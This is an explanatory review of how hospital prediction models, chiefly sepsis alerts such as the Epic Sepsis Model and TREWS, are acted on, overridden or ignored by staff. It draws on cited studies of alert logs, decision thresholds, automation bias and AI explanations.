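# Staff overrides and unrecorded workload in deployed clinical forecasting models

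## From forecast to action: how these systems work in a hospital

Hospitals use forecasting models to predict what will happen to a patient or to a service such as the emergency department. Most of the data come from the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps its patients' notes, measurements and orders. Such models are now common in the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 70% use AI to predict risks for inpatients and 53% use it to help with scheduling.

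A forecast affects a patient only if somebody notices it, believes it enough to act on it, and has the people and time to do so. Hospital records cover these human steps much less well than the computer's part.

### Predictions about patients, forecasts about services

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance of a future event for one patient. One example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic builds into its health record system, the leading one in the US. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt fluids and antibiotics lower the risk of death. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher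 risk, though the score is not a probability. When the score passes a threshold the health system has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis.

"Alert" here means a message from software. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish this from the alarm a bedside monitor sounds when a measurement goes out of range or a sensor fails.

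An operational forecast predicts activity in a service. NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice* describes a dashboard with a daily forecast of emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead, in total and by age group. The model relies mainly on past admissions and also uses temperature. Bed managers and operational planners use the dashboard to plan staffing and beds. For example, the notice explains that icy weather causes falls, so a hospital needs more plaster technicians. In December 2025 the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* reported that 50 organizations used the tool, with 170 active users a month. That averages three or four users per organization, so the forecast can affect everyone else only through what those few people do with it.

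Hospital staff also use some clinical prediction models to manage beds. Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, built such models for seven Connecticut hospitals. Every morning, the models estimate each inpatient's chances of discharge, intensive care and death. One patient's predicted risk of death rose from 1.9% to 23.8% from one morning to the next, and the software showed a red alert. Three days later, a green alert marked a likely discharge.

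### One sepsis alert, step by step

Suppose a patient on a medical ward has an infection that is getting worse. The process starts when a nurse measures the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure and types them into the record, possibly after seeing to other patients first. Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, measured this delay at a US children's hospital between 2013 and 2016. When nurses worked out a warning score in their heads, the median time from taking the vital signs to the score appearing in the record was 54 minutes. It fell to 20 minutes once the record calculated the score.

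In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) had observers in operating rooms time six events per operation and compare them with nurses' entries. Nurses entered 51% of the time stamps late, and 17% were wrong by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% for events entered immediately and 38% for those entered more than 20 minutes afterwards. The computer's delay is small by comparison. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports about three minutes between a clinician's entry and its use in a live prediction. The record normally holds the time of entry and the time the nurse gives for the event, but when the two differ, it does not hold the true time or the reason for the wait.

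Scoring and the comparison with the threshold are the best documented steps, because a computer does both. Tuttle and colleagues could review every score the sepsis model produced while it ran silently, with no clinician seeing the results. The threshold is a human choice. Tuttle and colleagues used 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that hospitals should consider beds and staff as well as the model's performance when they set the threshold, since somebody has to answer every extra alert. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found that published studies often omit thresholds and update intervals, so the choice is often hard to reconstruct from outside.

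Next comes the display. Amusa and colleagues describe five patterns:

- a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before going on
- a score on a dashboard or chart
- a list of high-risk patients
- a link to a ready-made set of orders
- a page or message to a particular team

A pop-up leaves a record of when it fired and which button closed it, but a dashboard may leave no record because there may be nothing to click. Studies are also inconsistent about who receives the alert, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*.

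It is harder to establish whether anyone noticed. The main evidence is the audit log, which US privacy law requires for security. *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* explains that each click that displays or changes patient data creates an entry with the action, time, patient and user. The log therefore records when someone opens a chart, but not when they glance at a colleague's screen. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* describes a larger gap. The log cannot show how long emergency physicians spend on the trackboard, the screen where they follow results for many patients at once, or how long they spend treating someone without touching a computer.

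A clinician then has to decide whether to act on the alert. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, describe a clinician at 2 AM who has seconds to decide whether to trust a sepsis alert. The algorithm has produced three such alerts in the shift, and the patient has no fever and looks well. If the software requires a reason for declining, the clinician picks one from a menu, and the reasoning behind that choice usually goes unrecorded.

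If the clinician acts, the health record stores a time-stamped entry for any order for blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids. It may not record a walk to the bedside, a phone call to a senior colleague or a decision to check again in half an hour. Orders can also go unrecorded. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot trial of alerts about wrongly dosed blood thinners. When a prescriber corrected an order because of the alert, the health record did not store the original order. These orders were therefore missing in exactly the cases where the alert had worked, and the team had to redesign the data capture.

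The last step is the outcome, and its record depends on staff more than it appears to. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis when clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics and a short bedside severity score had risen by two points or more. A patient whose infection nobody recognized could not meet that definition. When the orders exist, they do not show whether the clinician placed them because of the alert or would have placed them anyway.

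An operational forecast goes through similar steps but leaves fewer records. Users of the NHS dashboard can compare a past forecast with the admissions that followed and see how far off it was, but this doesn't show whether anyone changed a roster because of the forecast.

### The forms of override

An override is any departure from what the model recommends, whether or not anyone records it. Dismissal, in which a person opens the recommendation and records disagreement, is only one form.

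The most detailed evidence on the different forms comes from a simpler kind of alert, which follows a fixed rule and makes no forecast. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,243 firings of an alert in 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a patient with chronic kidney disease (CKD) had high blood pressure, and it offered ready-made orders for a drug, a blood test and a kidney specialist's electronic advice. Doctors had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it before they could proceed. Some comments dismissed the alert, such as "Does not have CKD". In 11 cases the doctor chose "will order different dose", which is a modification because the doctor follows the advice in an altered form.

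Non-response means an alert gets no recorded reply. In a 2019 evaluation at two Duke hospitals, which Amusa and colleagues review, a warning score based on vital signs set off 175,357 alerts, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The review lists this figure under "alert override rate", but a missing reply does not prove that nobody went to the patient. Some of those nurses may well have been at the bedside already.

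In a forced departure, staff would follow the recommendation but lack the people, beds or time. Amusa and colleagues also report an example of this, from a 2020 study of a model at Duke that listed patients likely to return to hospital after discharge. Case managers discussed the list but could arrange an intervention for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges, because resources were short and there was no clear action to take for some patients.

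Staff also sometimes accept a recommendation on screen without completing the action. In the kidney disease study, clicking "accept" sent the order to a basket, where it still needed a signature. Doctors placed the blood test order in 28% of firings and signed 32.5% of those orders, so they signed an order in about 9% of firings. They signed none of the requests for a specialist's advice.

A single override rate can hide all of this. Samal and colleagues report a rate of 59.6%, but the most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient, which are postponements more than refusals. A few doctors typed "already discussed" or "done", so their agreement was counted as an override. Deferrals to the next visit, another 14.6% of firings, were not counted, although those doctors had also put off the decision.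 Yet in the trial, doctors who saw the alert placed and signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% when the alert was hidden. Evidently many of them followed the advice but acted on it elsewhere in the record.

On a hypothetical night, a model issues five sepsis alerts, each recommending blood cultures and antibiotics. The log of that night can differ greatly from what happened.

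| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The doctor examines the patient, finds dehydration and declines | Declined |
| The doctor orders cultures, holds back antibiotics until the result, and declines because there is no button for "partly" | Declined |
| The doctor is already at the bedside giving antibiotics, and nobody answers the alert | No reply |
| The doctor agrees, but the only free nurse is with a patient who has collapsed | No reply |
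| The doctor clicks "accept", leaves for an emergency and signs nothing | Accepted |

The log shows one acceptance in five alerts, an override rate of 80%. But the patient whose alert was accepted got no treatment, while one of the patients whose alerts got no reply received the full treatment. Nobody doubted the alert in three of the five cases, so a hospital that responded to the 80% by training staff to trust the model would be addressing the wrong problem.

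### A ward of 1,000 patients

A hypothetical ward can illustrate how useful alerts are. It treats 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop the condition that the model is meant to predict. The model raises one alert for each of 120 patients.

| | Develop the condition | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the model raised an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern patients who have or develop the condition, here 40 of 120, or one in three, so staff see two false alerts for every true one. Lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity by catching some of the ten missed patients, but would generally reduce positive predictive value by adding false alerts. Raising the threshold would do the reverse.

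Real figures can be much worse. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. These figures count each hospital stay once, as in the imaginary ward. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. This hourly measure is closer to what a clinician on shift experiences.

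Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but this can make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the model's score for this ranking fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They suggest the likely reason is that an early false alert silences a later one that would have mattered.

A model's accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, can be a misleading measure of its usefulness. On the imaginary ward, accuracy is 40 plus 870 patients, or 91%. A model that never raised an alert would be correct for 950 patients, or 95%, but would help nobody. Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that a false sepsis alert takes up nursing time, exposes the patient to antibiotics and contributes to later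 alert fatigue (staff respond less after many unhelpful alerts), whereas a missed case may lead to death.

Net benefit accounts for this difference. It adds a point for each true alert and subtracts a penalty for each false one, weighted by the harm of a needless intervention relative to the benefit of catching a real case. The result shows whether using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. The model that never raises an alert has a net benefit of zero, despite its 95% accuracy. The usual calculation counts all 40 of the ward model's true alerts as benefits, which is right only if staff act on all 40.

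## How clinicians weigh a prediction against their own judgement

A clinician who receives an alert often already has a view of the patient's condition, and can improve it by examining the patient. The sensible course is to combine the score with that view, then ask whether the patient's chance of benefit justifies the treatment and the trouble involved.

### A rule for acting on a score

Decision theory expresses this as an inequality. The clinician should act if

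p × B > H + E

where p is the chance of the event given both the score and everything the clinician knows, B is the benefit of acting when the event is real, H is the harm that acting can do, and E is the effort it takes. Dividing by B gives a threshold: act when p is above (H + E) / B.

In the imaginary ward of 1,000 patients, 50 develop the condition and one alert in three is correct. If B is 10 units and H and E are 1 unit each, the threshold is 20%. A patient with an alert has a 33% chance of developing the condition, which is above the threshold, so a clinician who knows nothing else about the patient should act.

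The 33% comes from multiplying odds. Before any alert, the odds that a patient will develop the condition are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The model alerts for 80% of the patients who develop the condition and 8.4% of those who do not, so an alert is 9.5 times as common in the first group. Multiplying 1/19 by 9.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a chance of one in three. The clinician's own knowledge multiplies the odds in the same way, provided the model has not already used it.

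An override can therefore come from a change in any part of the rule. All the numbers below are invented.

| Reason for the override | What changes on the ward | Chance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No override) | Nothing | 33% | 20% |
| Information the model lacks | The patient's pulse is fast after a walk, which is four times as common in patients without the condition | 11% | 20% |
| A different reading of the same facts | The clinician attributes the same measurements to dehydration | 10% | 20% |
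| Low trust | The clinician treats the alert as 3 times as common in real cases, not 9.5 | 14% | 20% |
| High effort | The ward is short of nurses, so acting costs 3 units of effort | 33% | 40% |
| Fear of blame | The clinician expects criticism for needless antibiotics, which adds 2 units | 33% | 40% |

In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), an interview study of 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, a nurse did not want an alert at every small change in heart rate, since the patient might only have been walking. A clinician who overrides an alert because they know this is using the model well. If they instead read the same facts differently, they have no extra information, and either they or the model is weighing the facts badly.

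Blame can also lower the threshold for treatment, as when a hospital criticizes staff who ignore alerts. A penalty of 1 unit for doing nothing would lower the threshold to 10%, and the clinician would then treat the patient who had just been for a walk.

*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) identifies several of the same reasons from fieldwork, practitioner workshops and 22 earlier studies of deployed tools. These include cues that the model never receives, poor understanding of the tool, and extra labor. The model may also predict the wrong event, a problem the inequality does not show. In child welfare, for example, a tool may predict whether a family will be referred again in the long term, while the case worker has to decide whether a child is in danger now, so the case worker may have good reason to depart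 from even an accurate prediction.

### Four ways of using advice on sepsis

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they weighed a prediction against their own judgement. All worked at one large academic hospital group in the eastern United States, and most were senior physicians. Each assessed four patients on a screen, using real records with the names removed. For each patient, they chose whether to start or increase, reduce or stop, or leave unchanged two sepsis treatments: intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

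The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that goes beyond clinical prediction to recommend treatments. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, recommends the one of 25 dose combinations that it estimates from past records would reduce deaths most. Nobody can be certain whether its advice is right for a particular patient. The researchers chose moments when the advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

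Participants received no advice for their first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the model's classification of the patient, and for the fourth, they saw a ranking of five possible treatments.

Clinicians made the recommended choice on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and 33% of the time when they did not, so much of their apparent agreement with the advice would have happened anyway. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed a chart of influential measurements than when it used words alone, but they did not agree with it more often. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain part of the higher rating.

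The recordings revealed four patterns:

- **Ignore** (seven clinicians). The advice changed none of their 21 decisions, and in three of them the clinician never mentioned it.
- **Negotiate** (12 clinicians). They took parts of the advice and left others. In 14 of 36 decisions they agreed on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both, and some accepted a treatment but changed the dose or put it off for an hour or two.
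- **Consider** (three clinicians). They either took the whole recommendation or rejected it, and took it in three of nine decisions.
- **Rely** (two clinicians). They accepted at least part of the advice every time.

The decision rule explains much of this, because advice changes what a clinician does mainly when the case is close to the threshold. One doctor would have tried fluids first but was happy to follow the AI's advice to start a vasopressor, because the two options seemed about equally good. The clinicians who ignored the advice were mostly sure of their own assessment, so modest evidence would not have changed their decision. Several of them still came away less confident in it.

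Eleven of the 24 said the next step should be to find out more, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds or by using an ultrasound scanner. The simple rule leaves this option out. A bedside check does little harm and takes little effort, so it is worth doing even when the chance of disease is much too low to justify treatment. An alert may therefore have been useful even if the clinician examines the patient and orders nothing.

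Seniority did not explain the patterns. Both clinicians who relied on the AI were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. A survey about a live sepsis alert suggests that experience does matter. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, collected 114 responses from emergency staff in San Diego whose patients had set off the alert. Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed their management of the patient, compared with none of the more experienced physicians. But these are small groups reporting on themselves, and about half of the staff contacted did not reply.

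### Interviews with people who use the scores

Studies done on a screen don't capture the experience clinicians gain from using a system for months. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the Johns Hopkins sepsis model, at a 285-bed community hospital. TREWS had been running there for at least six months when the interviews took place, between October 2018 and April 2019.

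None of the 20 clinicians fully understood how the TREWS model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits. This bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They had come to trust the model by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing a colleague or department head recommend it, and learning how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled their own.

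They also thought that they had information the model lacked. As another emergency physician put it, the system "can't help you with what it can't see". To accommodate this, the developers had held back each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction that a clinician could check. This shortened the warning time but let clinicians confirm the alert by examining the patient themselves. When the researchers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, their answers included trial evidence and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

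Some of the 20 clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Several feared that regulators would use such systems to standardize care even where the clinician disagreed. These concerns are only indirect evidence about blame, and much weaker than the evidence that clinicians use information the model lacks. All 20 worked at one hospital where staff had readily adopted the system, so they may be more favorable toward it than clinicians elsewhere.

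Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Both hospitals used software that calculated a deterioration score of 0 to 8 or more from vital signs. Hospital policy required a response at each level of the score, from more frequent observations to an emergency team at the bedside.

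Nurses generally received the alerts and passed them on, while doctors responded by changing the treatment. Doctors found the score arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a particular event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses were more interested in a recommendation about what to do at each score, and a senior nurse doubted that many clinicians, especially beginners, think in probabilities. These preferences fit their jobs. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the probability to weigh it against harms that vary from patient to patient, whereas a nurse deciding whether to call the doctor has a narrower choice, for which a threshold can be set in advance.

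A fixed threshold works poorly for patients whose normal readings are unusual. One junior doctor described a patient who feels well with a blood pressure that is always around 95. When it dips to 89, below the limit of 90, the nurse has to call the doctor in the middle of the night, although both know that nothing has changed. The policy doesn't allow the nurse to use their knowledge of the patient to decide whether to call.

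Several nurses also described the opposite error, in which their staff suspected that a patient was deteriorating but did not call for help because the score had not reached the alert threshold. The staff had treated the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient was safe. The doctors said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score, so when staff did not call, the doctors could miss the warning they would have taken more seriously.

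Clinicians sometimes dismiss an alert without weighing it. In the Pennsylvania interviews, one clinician admitted to pressing the "no suspected sepsis" button many times just to clear the screen and get on with something else.

Clinicians' responses also depend on whether a prediction is more or less worrying than their own assessment. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Provider Use*, Yang, Aphinyanaphongs and colleagues studied a New York model from the first wave of Covid-19 that identified patients who could safely go home. In ten interviews, clinicians said they looked further when the model marked as high risk a patient they had thought was well, but tended to discount it when it marked as safe a patient they were worried about. This is reasonable if a death at home is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. It also meant that they used the model to find patients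 to keep, although its developers had built it to find patients to discharge. Use declined over time, partly because the predictions matched clinicians' own judgement too often to add anything new, and partly because clinicians discounted them when they differed.

### Too little weight and too much

Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) describes the best-known finding, by Dietvorst and colleagues, that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to trust its predictions, even though it clearly outperformed humans. But *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) cites studies in which people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice, and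 others that found no difference.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) looked for aversion to AI among doctors examining Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision, giving about 1,030 decisions in all. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended up with a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion matched it. This may reflect suspicion of the AI, since it is hard to explain as confidence in their own judgement.

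Rejecting good advice from a model can lead clinicians to the wrong diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a study of ear images, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of these disagreements and were right in 95.9% of those cases, but they were right in only 31.7% of the cases where they rejected it. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis less often than senior residents did (65.8% against 84.0%), but their rejections were no more accurate.

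Automation bias is the opposite error, in which someone follows a system's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. They asked 27 radiologists to read and classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

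Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop may be smaller in practice, since users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

A physician and an AI can make the same error because the case misleads both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is unusual in measuring how often this happens. When physicians could see the AI's wrong suggestion, they made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden from them, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Seeing the suggestion can therefore account for at most the difference of about 16 percentage points,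 which was not statistically significant. Studies that count every shared error as automation bias will overestimate it.

Physicians do much better when the advice is obviously dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and wrote down doses before seeing the AI's. Two of the AI's six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses of fluid or vasopressor.

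The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. Including those who asked for a senior or second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Although the physicians rejected most of the unsafe advice, it still influenced them, since vasopressor prescriptions shifted more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The results probably differ from those for the mammograms because an extreme dose is easy to spot, the physicians had already committed themselves to a dose of their own, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients.

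### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Showing clinicians the reasons for a prediction might help keep them from following a wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized survey of US hospital clinicians in 2022 and 2023. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

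Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the loss. The explanations should have made the fault easy to see because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

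Part of the trouble may be that clinicians do not consult the AI's explanations when they need them. Festor and colleagues collected usable eye-tracking data from 19 physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations any more than usual, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate.

Explanations from language models are easier to read, and they did better in a newer trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists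 being better able to spot the model's errors.

Their own figures only partly support that explanation. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, "following" means giving the top diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
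| A list of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected GPT-4's wrong answers far more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a list, but no more often than when it gave only a diagnosis. They accepted its correct answers more often with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong.

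The clearest warning here concerns the list of five possible diagnoses. Doctors routinely think in such lists, so the format looks natural, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete. Results for images are less dramatic. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also highlighting the parts of the scan behind each prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

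On this evidence, hospitals should not count on explanations to protect patients from a model's mistakes. Explanations can make correct predictions more persuasive to clinicians, but they may do the same for wrong ones.

### Why more trust is not always better

Hospitals often treat low trust as the obstacle to overcome. Whether raising it helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose staff become more willing to follow every recommendation, good or bad. If a share q of the extra advice they follow is right, each right piece gains G and each wrong piece loses L, the change helps only when

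q × G > (1 − q) × L

This probably holds for the ear images, since the AI was right in at least 379 of the 499 disagreements. Tuttle and colleagues found that the Epic sepsis model gave about six false alerts for each true one. At that rate, acting on every alert would do more good than harm only if the benefit of treating a real case were more than about six times the harm of treating a false one. That may well be true for a quick bedside check, but it is much less clear for a course of antibiotics.

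A better aim than high acceptance is for clinicians to follow the recommendations that are right and reject those that are wrong. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and each follow 80. The first chooses at random and follows 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. The second can usually tell them apart and follows 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones. A hospital that measured only acceptance would rate the two doctors equally. If it raised acceptance to 100%, the second doctor would follow 4 more right recommendations and 16 more wrong ones.

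Most clinicians seem to fall between these two doctors. Festor and colleagues' physicians let 71% of safe recommendations stand and 17% of unsafe ones, so they could clearly tell the difference when the error was gross. Sivaraman and colleagues found that even the clinicians who negotiated tended to bring a fixed level of trust or skepticism to every patient. How much people say they trust the advice is not a reliable guide to whether they will follow it. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mostly of nurses, reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

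Changing when clinicians see a prediction might help, but the evidence conflicts. Some of the Brisbane clinicians wanted to examine the patient before seeing any suggested diagnosis, because they had watched colleagues fixate on sepsis and miss something more obvious. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a view, but had little effect afterwards. Both can be true, because early advice has more influence, which helps only if the advice is good.

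Experience does not reliably teach clinicians when to distrust a model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labeled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. Both groups responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though they saw the result of each treatment.

Doctors on real wards get weaker feedback than that experiment provided. If a model predicts that a patient can safely go home, and the doctor keeps the patient in hospital anyway and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been right. But Yang and colleagues point out that doctors are unlikely to recognise an uneventful stay as evidence of this.

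## What alert records show about dismissal and non-response

Alert records can cover thousands of clinicians working ordinary shifts with real patients, whereas interviews and experiments usually include a few dozen. But the records contain only what clinicians entered in the software.

The record for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis model, is unusually detailed. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analyzed its use at two academic and three community hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, DC area between April 2018 and March 2020.

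TREWS displays each alert as an icon in the clinician's patient list, without interrupting their work. A physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can click the icon to see what set off the alert, then confirm or dismiss it by recording whether they believe the patient has sepsis at that moment. They can also carry on working without answering.

### What clinicians did with 31,591 alerts

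TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%). Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Clinicians responded much more often than in the earlier systems Henry and colleagues cite, where response rates ranged from 6% to 45%.

The researchers later applied fixed criteria to the health records and identified 9,805 visits by patients with sepsis, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033 (82%). The following table uses their counts to break down the flagged visits, with some cells calculated by subtraction.

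| Clinician's recorded response | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| None | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

By this measure, clinicians were usually right to dismiss an alert, since 87% of the alerts they dismissed were for patients who did not meet the criteria. But they also dismissed alerts for 2,215 patients who met the criteria, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet them.

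Counts of dismissed alerts are an imperfect measure of error, because a clinician could correctly dismiss an alert for a patient who developed sepsis the next day. A dismissal can also be wrong under one definition of sepsis and right under another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases.

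Within three hours, clinicians had answered 74% of alerts for patients with sepsis and 72% of alerts for patients without it. The similarity makes sense, because clinicians generally have to look at the patient before they know which kind of alert it is. They eventually answered 95% of alerts for patients with sepsis and 88% of the others. Patients with sepsis tend to stay longer, which may have given clinicians more time to answer.

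To examine wrong dismissals, Henry and colleagues narrowed the group to 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert. All had an evaluation within three hours, received antibiotics within 24 hours after the alert, and had a full course, meaning at least four days or until death or transfer. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them (29%).

All 712 patients received antibiotics within a day of the alert, because the researchers included only patients who did. Dismissing an alert in this group could therefore at most delay treatment. The study excluded patients who waited longer than a day, for whom a dismissal could have done the most harm.

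Among flagged patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with the alert, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics quickly. The researchers could adjust for how ill the patient was, but not for whether the doctor already suspected sepsis.

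These figures come from a preprint. The journal version, Henry, Adams and colleagues' *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), gives the same 9,805 sepsis cases, rates of 82%, 89% and 38%, and 1.85 hours. The preprint is the only source used here for the counts of 2,463 and 712.

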